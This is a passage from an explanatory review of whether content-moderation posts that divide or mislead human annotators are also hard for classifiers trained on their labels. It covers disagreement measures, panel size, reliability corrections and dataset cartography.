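# Whether items that are hard for human annotators are also hard for classifiers trained on their labels

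## Two checks on the same input, and what makes an item hard

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a platform should remove, restrict or leave up. Large platforms divide this work between human reviewers and classifiers. A classifier is a program that assigns a category, such as "harmful" or "harmless", to an item (one text, image or conversation). For most classifiers, annotators label thousands of items by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches their labels.

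Two checks should catch more than one, but how much more depends on whether they fail on the same items. If the classifier misses the same posts that reviewers miss, it adds less protection than its accuracy suggests. Researchers have mostly studied this overlap by asking whether items that are hard for human annotators are also hard for a classifier trained on their labels.

### From a label to a live decision

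Twitter's system in 2022 is a good model of the arrangement. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) used about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million individual labels, with a median of five raters per tweet. The aim was to find "marginally abusive" tweets so that Twitter could avoid recommending them to people who did not follow the accounts that posted them. A platform could work the same way and also employ reviewers who see some of the posts its classifier sees.

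A football fan on this platform writes, "Someone should shut that referee up for good." The platform shows the post to five annotators, along with its written policy on threats. Three call it harmful, while two take it as a figure of speech and call it harmless. The platform goes by majority vote and records "harmful" as the gold label, the single label it will treat as correct. It loses the record of the two dissenting votes unless it keeps a soft label, which is the full distribution of votes, in this case 60 percent harmful and 40 percent harmless.

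Entropy measures how divided the votes are. It is the sum, over the possible labels, of −p log₂ p, where p is the share of annotators who chose that label. With two labels, it ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes split evenly. A four-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.72, and the three-to-two vote on the referee post has an entropy of 0.97.

Training then adjusts the classifier's weights, which are many millions of numbers. The training procedure feeds the classifier the post, compares its output with the gold label and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, then does the same for the other posts. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually lasts for several. The output is a probability between 0 and 1. For the referee post, it might be 0.35 for "harmful" after one epoch and 0.65 after five. Training has pushed this score toward the labels,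 but a score of 0.65 does not guarantee that 65 in 100 such posts are harmful.

Months later another fan writes nearly the same sentence about another referee, in a post no annotator has seen. The classifier gives it 0.62, and a separate rule turns that score into an action. The platform might remove everything above 0.95, publish everything below 0.30 and send the rest to a reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division, in which a model makes the prediction and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. The reviewer works alone, without four colleagues who could outvote a mistake, and decides that the post is a joke and can stay up.

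The two checks affect each other. The classifier's score helps to decide which posts a reviewer sees, so a harmful post that scores 0.02 may never reach a reviewer unless a user reports it. Reviewers' decisions also become training data. Meta (2024) states that it uses the information from every reviewer decision to train its technology. The classifier can therefore learn mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

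Platforms have begun to use large language models to moderate content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the model receives the written policy as an instruction and needs no labeled training set. At Meta, language models have taken over half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relays staff complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and Meta's reply that they make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people still train the models and that the company tests the models' decisions against those of its most experienced reviewers. The classifier that learns from majority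 votes remains the clearest case to study, because it is easiest to see there how people's judgments lead to the program's errors.

### Three meanings of "hard"

An item may be called "hard" because people disagree about it, because people are wrong about it, or because the classifier is unsure or wrong. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) complain that researchers have similarly conflated annotator disagreement, data complexity (the features of an item that make it difficult to classify) and data uncertainty (noise in the data that no improvement to a model can remove).

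Disagreement is the easiest to observe, since it needs only several labels for each item. It does not show that anybody has made a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates annotation errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where the text is ambiguous or more than one answer is defensible. In toxicity labeling, the variation depends partly on who is reading. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, other things equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+. The odds were 0.78 times as high for participants who regularly saw others targeted, possibly because they had become desensitized. More careful labeling would not remove these differences.

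Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and detecting their error takes a better standard, such as a specialist's judgment, an appeal, or context they lacked. In December 2021, a Facebook post showed an edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon in which the city full of rats was named Knin, after the city in Croatia, and the piper drove the rats away in a tractor. The details alluded to a 1995 Croatian military operation that reportedly displaced and killed Serb civilians. Users reported the post 397 times. According to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, about 40 Croatian-speaking moderators judged that it did not break the hate speech policy. Meta later concluded that all the earlier reviews were wrong. The Board attributed the errors to moderators reading the policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats.

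The same thing can happen on the imagined platform with a coded slur. Suppose a group of users adopts the name of a fruit as an insult for an ethnic minority, and all five annotators take a post about "too much of that fruit in our town" literally. The entropy of their votes is zero and the gold label is "harmless". After training on this post and others like it, the classifier gives the post a 0.03 chance of being harmful, which is a confident prediction that matches the gold label. The post is hard only in the sense that people got it wrong. If someone who knows the code then corrects the label, the classifier's answer becomes an error too, although the classifier has not changed.

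The third meaning therefore depends on the labels used to judge the classifier. A score near 0.5 shows that a classifier is undecided, whatever the truth may be, but deciding whether it is wrong requires a label, which usually comes from annotators. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag's standard model reached an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scored a random abusive tweet above a random acceptable one 98 times in 100. But "abusive" in that test meant that most raters had said so, and a tweet that the raters and the model both misjudged would have counted as a success. Performance also depends on whose labels are counted. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a comment-toxicity task on which performance falls from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation properly includes labels from outside the majority.

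Some items are hard only for the classifier. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective toxicity scorer, gives the example of a naively trained model that scored the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 for toxicity. Hardly any annotator would make that mistake. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors in Perspective to the training set, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The team had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy. Even when each label is correct, a classifier can learn a false rule from an unbalanced sample.

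### What it means for the checks to be independent

Two checks are independent if the probability that one misses an item is the same whether or not the other missed it. This definition has to be applied to harmful items only, because most posts are harmless and both checks pass nearly all of them, so they would usually agree even if their failures were unrelated. The important failure is the joint miss, a harmful item that both the reviewer and the classifier pass. Suppose each misses one harmful post in ten. One in a hundred gets past both if the misses are independent, but one in ten does if they miss exactly the same posts, which is no better than using a single check.

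The errors of the two checks can be dependent even when neither check influences the other. Suppose the reviewer never sees the classifier's score and no reviewer's verdict ever enters the training set. Some harmful posts are blunt and some are sly. If both the reviewer and the classifier are more likely to miss sly posts, then a post the reviewer missed is more likely to be sly, and so more likely to have been missed by the classifier too. Shared difficulty is this positive association, across items, between people's chance of error and the classifier's.

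Published work on combined systems does not always allow for both checks failing on the same item. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a pipeline in which reviewers examine the top-ranked tweets, and it assumes that they successfully deal with every hateful tweet they examine. That assumption rules out the problem, but real reviewers do miss things, as the Knin cartoon shows. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that moderates with both people and software. Its annotators judged 34.6 percent of a set of "near-moderated" posts unsafe, though Bluesky's moderation service had not labeled them. This shows that harmful posts get past a combined system, but not whether both checks examined those posts and failed or no person ever looked at them.

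Among harmful items, is the classifier more likely to miss the ones people are more likely to miss, and how much does that raise the chance that both miss the same item?

Researchers usually express the first half as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it depends only on the order of the values. For example, suppose five posts have ten annotators each. The share of annotators in the minority is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the classifier's chance of error is 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.60. The Spearman correlation is 1 because both quantities put the posts in the same order. The Pearson correlation is only 0.79 because the chance of error rises much more sharply at the last post. Two studies that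 report different kinds of correlation can therefore give different figures for the same data.

### Why the answer is not obvious

There are two good reasons to expect that items hard for annotators will also be hard for classifiers. A classifier learns only from human labels, so if annotators consistently misread a kind of post, it learns to misread it too. An ambiguous text is also ambiguous for any reader. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with people on text-labeling tasks. On texts where two human annotators agreed, the models matched a third person's held-out label about 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent where the two disagreed. The paper concludes that much of the gap between models and people comes from the text or the labeling instructions. But part of the drop would appear with any model, because one person's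 label is harder to predict when people disagree about the text.

There is also a good case that humans and classifiers make separate errors. Many human mistakes are slips, and a slip by one annotator in five rarely changes a majority vote, so the classifier may never learn it. Software also has no equivalent of the slips a tired reviewer makes at the end of a shift. The classifier instead depends on statistical patterns in its training data, which can lead it to label a film festival as toxic. Meta gives an example from misinformation in which two images look almost the same, but a change of two words makes a false headline true. People see the difference fairly easily, but it is hard for machines to detect.

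*Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, found that when annotators agreed poorly with one another, an AI model usually agreed poorly with them too. The study takes this as a sign that things like sarcasm and trolling are hard to detect. Sympathy was an exception. Annotators' agreement with one another was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the model's agreement with them was 0.24 on a similar scale.

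These figures compare whole categories, but the chance that both checks miss the same post depends on the individual post. *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) notes that in linguistic labeling, a model can find the same features difficult as people do but make its mistakes on different instances. Surface features of the text are also poor predictors of difficulty. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tested sentence length, word rarity, readability and similar measures on a language inference dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, these measures explained less than 5 percent of the variation in annotators' entropy and less than 10 percent in any measure of difficulty for the model. Annotators' entropy, however, tended to be higher on items that were harder for the model.

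An investigator has to measure difficulty item by item for both people and the classifier, starting with people because their labels are also used to evaluate the classifier. Dataset cartography tracks the probability that the classifier gives to each item's gold label across training epochs. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can place people and classifiers on a common scale. Comparing annotator disagreement directly with the classifier's uncertainty tests the link without relying on a gold label. Much of this work uses language inference data, so the investigator must then check whether the findings hold for toxicity, hate speech and safety labels. If they do, the investigator needs to know why the items are hard, because better labels can correct an error that the classifier learned from annotators but cannot supply context that a post lacks. The investigator needs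 all of this before using the overlap between the two difficulties to estimate the chance that both checks miss.

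## Measuring how hard each item is for people

Researchers usually measure how hard an item is for people by how much its annotators disagree. This measure depends heavily on how many people labeled the item, and it can miss items that nearly everyone gets wrong.

### Minority share, entropy and doubt

The simplest measure is the minority share, which is 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the most popular label. Mickus and colleagues call it dissensus. The three-to-two vote on the referee post gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a five-to-zero vote gives 1 − 1 = 0. Another measure is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the labels, where p is the share of annotators who chose each label. It is 0.97 for the first vote and 0 for the second.

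With two labels, minority share and entropy put items in the same order, so a Spearman correlation is the same with either. With three or more labels, the orders can differ. Suppose ten annotators choose between "hateful", "offensive" and "harmless". A 6–4–0 vote and a 6–2–2 vote both have a minority share of 0.4, because minority share doesn't depend on how the dissenting votes are split, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37. The maximum entropy rises with the number of labels, so *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) divides entropy by the logarithm of that number, which puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1.

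Both measures ignore the distance between labels. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 have the same entropy as 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, although only the second set shows a real conflict. For graded ratings, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) uses the variance, which is 0.3 for the mild case and 4.8 for the conflict. The paper adds an "opposition index" to detect two opposed camps. The index is twice the smaller of the shares of low and high ratings, multiplied by 1 minus the share of middle ratings. It is 0 for the mild case and 0.8 for the conflict.

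Votes also don't show how unsure annotators were. Five annotators may all hesitate and then choose "harmless", while five others split three to two with complete confidence. Asking annotators whether they are unsure can separate these cases. *Emotion Ratings* (2021) found that annotators of emotion disagreed less when they reported high confidence, so self-reports and votes overlap as measures. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) still treats them differently, with low confidence as noise in the measurement and disagreement as uncertainty in the item itself. Self-reports also miss some difficult items, because an annotator who has never seen a coded slur has no reason to feel unsure about it.

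An explicit "can't tell" option needs careful scoring. If the investigator drops those votes, four "harmful" votes and one "can't tell" look unanimous. If "can't tell" counts as an ordinary label, an item that nobody could answer also looks unanimous, with an entropy of zero. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, avoid both problems by defining ambiguity as the probability that an annotator either can't answer the item or answers differently from a second annotator who can answer it. The formula is 1 − Σqₖ² / (1 − u), where u is the share of "can't tell" votes and each qₖ is the share for one of the real labels. A three-to-two split between two real labels scores 0.48, four "harmful" votes with one "can't tell" score 0.2, and an item that nobody can answer scores 1 by definition.

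### What a small panel misses

An item's annotators are a sample of all the people who might have labeled it. Suppose 80 percent of those people would call a post harmful and the other 20 percent would call it harmless. The chance that five of them, picked at random, all give the same answer is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33 percent. About a third of such posts would therefore look as easy as posts on which everybody agrees.

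| Split among all possible annotators | 3 agree | 5 agree | 10 agree | 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Five votes are also a coarse measure. With two labels, the minority share can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If 80% of annotators would give a post one label and 20% the other, its true entropy is 0.72 bits, but panels of five give 0.55 on average. Small panels therefore make contested posts look easier, and they also make their scores noisier.

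A small experiment in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020) suggests that a unanimous vote on a document can be a poor predictor of whether annotators will agree on it again. Ten annotators relabeled 37 documents about economic policy uncertainty, with about five annotators per document. The earlier labels had been unanimous for some documents and contested for others. Only 37 percent of the previously unanimous documents were unanimous again, slightly more than the share of contested documents that became unanimous. Pairwise agreement was about the same in both groups.

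Researchers can report this uncertainty for each item. Klugmann and Kondermann start with a range of possible splits in how people would label an item, then use the votes to work out how plausible each split is. If every split was equally likely beforehand, a five-to-zero vote leaves a 5 percent chance that fewer than 61 percent of people would choose that label. A twenty-to-zero vote leaves a 5 percent chance that fewer than 87 percent would.

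The right number of annotators depends on what is being measured. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning from Disagreement* that when annotators decided what a pronoun referred to, ambiguity began to show only with at least five annotations per item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarization between groups of annotators improved only marginally beyond about 20 annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) drew panels of 3 to 100 annotators from items with 100 labels each, trained models on the resulting soft labels, and found that the number of annotators needed depended on the metric.

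An item's measured difficulty also depends on who annotates it. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separated item difficulty from annotator effects and found that disagreement depended heavily on annotators' stable personal tendencies and on which pairs consistently agreed or clashed. Item ambiguity was not the dominant factor. If strict annotators label one batch of posts and a mixed group labels another, the mixed group's batch will look harder even if the posts are equally difficult.

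### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Noise in the annotators' votes weakens any measured correlation between how hard items are for people and how hard they are for the classifier. Correcting for this requires the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation across items that comes from real differences between the items. An investigator can estimate reliability directly by having two separate panels label the same items, computing the measure for each panel and correlating the results.

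*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) reports a reliability of 0.574 for single ratings of how similar two words are, and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts such gains. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Single toxicity labels are usually much less reliable, and *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4. For a single-rating reliability of 0.3, the formula predicts 0.68 for an average of five ratings and 0.90 for an average of 20.

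Those figures describe the average rating and should not be used for disagreement. If half the posts in a set split 95/5 toward "harmful" and the other half split 95/5 toward "harmless", the average label reliably separates the two halves, but every post has the same true minority share. All the variation in the observed minority share is then noise, so the reliability of that share is zero. Estimating the reliability of disagreement requires computing the minority share or entropy within each panel and correlating those values across panels.

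The correction itself dates from 1904 and is the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman. It applies to Pearson correlations, despite the name he shares with the rank correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose annotator disagreement correlates at 0.44 with how hard items are for the classifier, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.9, which is about 0.67, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.66. This estimates the correlation between perfectly reliable measures of the same two quantities.

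The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Small panels already depart from this assumption, because they tend to understate the entropy of contested items but always get truly unanimous ones right. Shared errors are a more serious problem. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that positively correlated errors can inflate a correlation. In its model, if the true correlation is 0.3 and both measures contain the same error, with half the variance of the true differences, the observed correlation is (0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.53. Each measure has a reliability of 0.67, so the correction moves the estimate further from 0.3, to 0.80.

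When the same five votes supply both the disagreement measure and the gold label, the two can easily share errors. If 80 percent of people would give a post one label and 20 percent the other, a panel of five has about a 6 percent chance of choosing the minority label, usually by three votes to two. The post then looks highly contested, and a classifier that gives the answer most people would give is marked wrong. Using one group of annotators to measure disagreement and another to set the gold label keeps the same votes from distorting both.

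The corrected correlation can be unstable even when the assumptions hold. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, points out that the usual confidence interval treats the reliabilities as known exactly. In an example with each estimate based on 100 cases, allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities widened the interval from 0.95–1 to 0.84–1. The formula for the wider interval assumes roughly normal scores, but disagreement scores often cluster at zero. An investigator with the raw votes can instead get an interval by resampling the items many times and repeating the whole calculation each time. The uncorrected correlation should appear beside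 the corrected one.

### Why disagreement is not error

Even a reliable measure of disagreement does not show whether any annotator is wrong, or which one. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both be right. The term covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators and differences of opinion, but not accidental errors. On the referee post, one annotator might click the wrong button. Two others might read "shut that referee up for good" differently, one as a threat and the other as a complaint. Another two might agree that it is a joke but disagree about whether jokes about violence are harmful.

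Slips are the easiest to deal with, because two annotators seldom slip on the same item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out items with only three annotations, since a single dissenting label may be a wrong click. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes on an item might be 100 times less likely than one. That is about the ratio for three annotators who each slip 1 percent of the time. If they each slip 10 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 9, so two dissenters are weaker evidence of a real difference when annotators are careless.

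Ambiguity often shrinks when annotators receive more information. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish toxicity disagreements that more context, expertise or time would resolve from those that would remain. Uma and colleagues describe cases that more detailed guidelines did not settle, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, on which even expert annotators disagreed.

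Differences in values or standards should persist even when annotators attend to the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested this on posts in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. On posts where annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap in highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Inattentive reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these splits, and the results suggest that people have different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than offensive. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the data cannot show whether these thresholds come from culture or personal habit.

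The mix of causes of disagreement varies by task. Uma and colleagues report that in a large collection of labels for pronouns and other references, 64 percent of items had some disagreement, but only about 9 percent were ambiguous. Counting every item with disagreement there as hard would greatly overstate the number of hard items.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

With two labels, the minority share is the proportion of annotators who are wrong if the majority is right. If the majority is wrong, that proportion is 1 minus the minority share. A three-to-two vote therefore means that either 40 or 60 percent are wrong, and a five-to-zero vote means that either nobody or everybody is. No disagreement measure can distinguish a unanimous correct vote from a unanimous wrong one, such as the vote on the coded slur about fruit.

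High agreement across a dataset doesn't guarantee that the majority label is correct. Uma and colleagues compare two datasets with expert or gold labels. In one, at least 15 annotators judged whether each medical sentence stated that one thing caused another. Average agreement was 0.86, but the majority matched the expert on only 75 percent of sentences. In the other, ten annotators judged whether one text followed from another. Agreement was lower, at 0.63, but the majority matched the gold label 90 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches in the medical dataset may be the expert's mistakes, since a single expert labeled each sentence.

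Giving more weight to annotators whose pattern of votes suggests they are more accurate does not reliably solve the problem. It raised accuracy from 90 to 98 percent on a task about whether a phrase introduces something new, but only from 75 to 76 percent on the medical sentences. Weighting can reduce the influence of careless annotators, but it helps little when good annotators share a misreading.

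Raters labeling toxicity can make the same mistake in several ways. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who look for swear words and miss abuse that contains none, and raters who skim a long comment and miss one toxic passage. A whole panel working quickly could make either mistake. The same survey reports that amateur raters were more likely than experts to label items as hate speech, so shared mistakes can include false positives as well as missed abuse.

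Investigators need expert reference labels to estimate how often people are wrong, or how often both checks miss, particularly where annotators may lack the language, context or knowledge of codes that the policy assumes. They don't need them if they only want to know whether a classifier is undecided where people disagree. The experts should see the context and label items independently before they discuss their differences. They must also check unanimous items, because reviewing only split votes can't reveal mistakes that everyone made. If they check 300 randomly chosen unanimous items and find no errors, the true error rate among such items is probably below 1 percent. Where the policy allows two readings, the experts should record both.

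### Choosing annotators and measures

An investigator can settle the design with a pilot before looking at any classifier scores:

1. Decide whether the study concerns disagreement or error. If it concerns error, arrange for expert labels on a random sample that includes unanimous items.
2. Collect about 20 labels on each of a few hundred items, assigning annotators at random. Use the real policy and context, and offer a "can't tell" option.
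3. Use the minority share for two labels, entropy for three or more unordered labels, and variance with the opposition index for graded ratings. Score "can't tell" votes separately or with Klugmann and Kondermann's measure.
4. Split each item's annotators at random into two panels of five, compute the chosen measure for each panel and correlate the results across items. Repeat with many random splits, then with panels of ten.
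5. Choose the smallest panel that gives acceptable reliability. With 10,000 labels to spend, five annotators cover 2,000 items and 20 cover only 500, so a larger panel has to justify the loss of items.
6. In the main study, use separate annotators for the disagreement measure and the gold label, and keep every individual vote.

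## Measuring a classifier's difficulty by dataset cartography

A large classifier can eventually fit almost any label in its training set, so its final scores on those items do not show which ones were hard to learn. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) therefore record the probability that the classifier gives to each item's gold label at the end of every training epoch. They then describe each item by the average of its probabilities and how much they vary. Training already produces these probabilities, so the method takes little more computation than training the classifier once.

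### From training probabilities to a map

Let p₁ be the probability of the gold label after the first epoch, p₂ the probability after the second, and so on up to the last epoch, E. The method uses three measures:

gold-label confidence μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

correctness = the share of epochs in which the gold label has the highest probability

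Suppose three posts on the imagined platform have the gold label "harmful". The first is a blunt threat. The second, "We got murdered on Saturday", is a complaint about a lost match. A recording error gave it the wrong label. The third is a sarcastic remark about a linesman. Training lasts five epochs.

| Post | Gold-label probability after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
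| Blunt threat | .55, .70, .80, .85, .90 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Wrongly labeled complaint | .30, .35, .25, .30, .30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Sarcastic remark | .20, .70, .40, .80, .50 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.4 |

The correctness of the sarcastic remark counts the tie in the last epoch as an error.

A data map plots every item, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Items with high confidence and low variability, such as the threat, are "easy to learn". Items with low confidence and low variability, such as the complaint, are "hard to learn". Items with high variability, such as the sarcastic remark, are "ambiguous". The regions have no fixed borders. To select a subset, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the items by one of the measures and took the top third, so an item's region depends partly on the rest of the dataset.

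Confidence also limits variability. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, an item with confidence μ can have a variability of at most √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.50 at a confidence of 0.50. The points on a data map therefore form an arch, with the most variable items near the middle of the confidence scale.

"Ambiguous" here describes the classifier's behavior during training. If a post splits annotators 60/40, the classifier might give its label a probability of 0.60 in every epoch. The post would then have no variability and fall outside all three regions, so an investigator who counted only the "ambiguous" items would miss it.

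The term "confidence" can also mislead, because it refers to the probability of the gold label, not of the classifier's preferred answer. *SOI Matters* (2025) draws similar maps but averages the highest probability, whichever label it belongs to, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable. On the wrongly labeled complaint, the classifier gives "harmless" an average probability of 0.70, so confidence would be 0.70 in the *SOI Matters* version instead of 0.30.

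Swayamdipta and colleagues built the maps to describe datasets and find problems in them, and they studied the regions by training models on one at a time. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on only the most variable third of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. Its accuracy on a separately collected test was 87.6 percent, compared with 86.0 percent after training on the full set, but its accuracy on WinoGrande's own validation items was a point lower. When trained on only the most variable 17 percent, the model did no better than chance until the researchers replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones. High variability therefore identifies items that are useful to a model that has also seen easy ones, which is not the same as identifying items that are hard for people.

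### Confidence compared with annotators' agreement

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with people's judgments on the development set of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Each item has labels from five annotators. They checked whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, broke ties at random, and averaged the results. A unanimous vote scores 1 and a four-to-one vote scores 0.8. A three-to-two vote scores only 0.3 on average, because removing one of the three majority voters leaves a tie.

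Annotator agreement rose with the classifier's confidence in the gold label. Among items with similar confidence, variability added little information about agreement. The paper shows this in a heat map where each cell groups items with similar confidence and variability, and the cell's color gives their average agreement. It reports no correlation across individual items. Averaging within cells removes much of the scatter, so the trend across cells could be clear even if the correlation across items is modest. SNLI's development set also leaves out items with no majority label, which are among the most contested.

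Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of a subset of items from SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Steele averaged each item's loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the gold label falls, over 39 points in training. Ranking items by average loss gave almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by gold-label confidence (a correlation beyond −0.99). Average loss correlated positively with the entropy of annotators' labels in all 25 combinations of model, training method and dataset. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.43 on SNLI and from 0.06 to 0.20 on MNLI, so entropy accounted for at most about 18 percent of the variation in loss.

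Steele's models had trained on the items being measured. Mickus and colleagues obtained similar figures using ChaosNLI items that their models had not seen in training. For two groups of models, the correlation between the entropy of annotators' labels and low gold-label probability over training was 0.44 and 0.37 on SNLI, and 0.11 and 0.18 on MNLI. Steele suggests that MNLI's mix of genres makes some items hard for reasons unrelated to annotator disagreement.

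ChaosNLI probably understates the link between human and classifier difficulty in ordinary data. It includes only items on which no more than three of the original five annotators agreed, so few of them are obvious to everyone. A narrower range of difficulty usually lowers a correlation, so these figures are not directly comparable with a result from a random sample of posts.

A different measure of human difficulty gives a similar result. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits that an image might show. Models trained on majority labels were less confident on images that made more annotators unsure, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.47. The correlations were stronger for models trained on soft labels. *Don't Blame the Data,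 Blame the Model* (2024), which studied hateful and offensive text, also found lower confidence where annotators disagreed more.

### How much of the link is built in

Part of this correlation would appear even if the classifier predicted people's judgments perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a post harmful, 40 percent would call it harmless, and the gold label is "harmful". The classifier would give that label a probability of 0.6, which is its gold-label confidence. On a post that everybody calls harmful, its confidence would be 1. The confidence is lower on the first post only because people disagree about it.

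Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) describe such a predictor in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, where they use it to criticize a different measure, calibration. Their "oracle" outputs the exact distribution of human labels for each item. If the gold label is the majority vote, the oracle always picks the right answer, but its average confidence on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI is only about 0.75 because people disagree. Its confidence in the gold label is always 1 minus the share of annotators who chose another label, so confidence and human disagreement have a correlation of exactly −1. An investigator who took low confidence as evidence of error would wrongly conclude that the oracle has difficulty with the same items as the annotators.

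Real classifiers trained on majority votes are not given the 60/40 split. But the training set may contain many similar posts, each labeled by its own panel of five. If 60 percent of people would call each of these posts "harmful", about 68 percent of the panels will choose that label, and an output of 0.68 will minimize the classifier's average loss on them. Majority voting therefore raises the probability of the majority label from 0.6 to 0.68, which is still lower than for posts on which people agree unanimously.

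Small panels add to the effect. If the classifier outputs 0.68 for "harmful" on the 32 percent of posts with the gold label "harmless", its confidence in the gold label is only 0.32, so these posts count as hard. Steele acknowledges that less reliable majority labels could raise the loss on contested items, although with 100 votes chance rarely decides the majority unless opinion is almost evenly split.

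The correlation is still informative, because a classifier that gave every gold label a probability of 0.99 would show no link with disagreement. A link therefore indicates that the classifier's output reflects something about how people disagree, but it does not establish that the classifier is more likely to miss the posts that people miss. On the imagined platform, a post that scores 0.6 goes to a reviewer, and a harmful post gets through without review only if it scores below 0.30.

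An investigator can separate the two by taking the share of a fresh panel's votes that went to the gold label and subtracting the classifier's probability for that label. For the 60/40 post, the gap is zero if the classifier's probability is 0.6, and 0.4 if it is 0.2. If the gap grows as disagreement rises, the classifier does worse on contested items than their split alone would explain; if it doesn't, the correlation may be entirely built in. The investigator can also count the classifier's errors at each level of disagreement, using gold labels from experts or a large separate panel. Measures of uncertainty that ignore the gold label avoid part of the problem, and Mickus and colleagues found that these measures usually correlated less with human disagreement.

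### Low confidence as a sign of a wrong label

Low confidence can also mean that the gold label is wrong. One hard-to-learn SNLI item pairs "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" with "The pedestrians are outside." Its gold label is "contradiction", though the second sentence follows from the first. This item is easy for people and probably for the classifier, which has low confidence in the gold label because its own answer is better.

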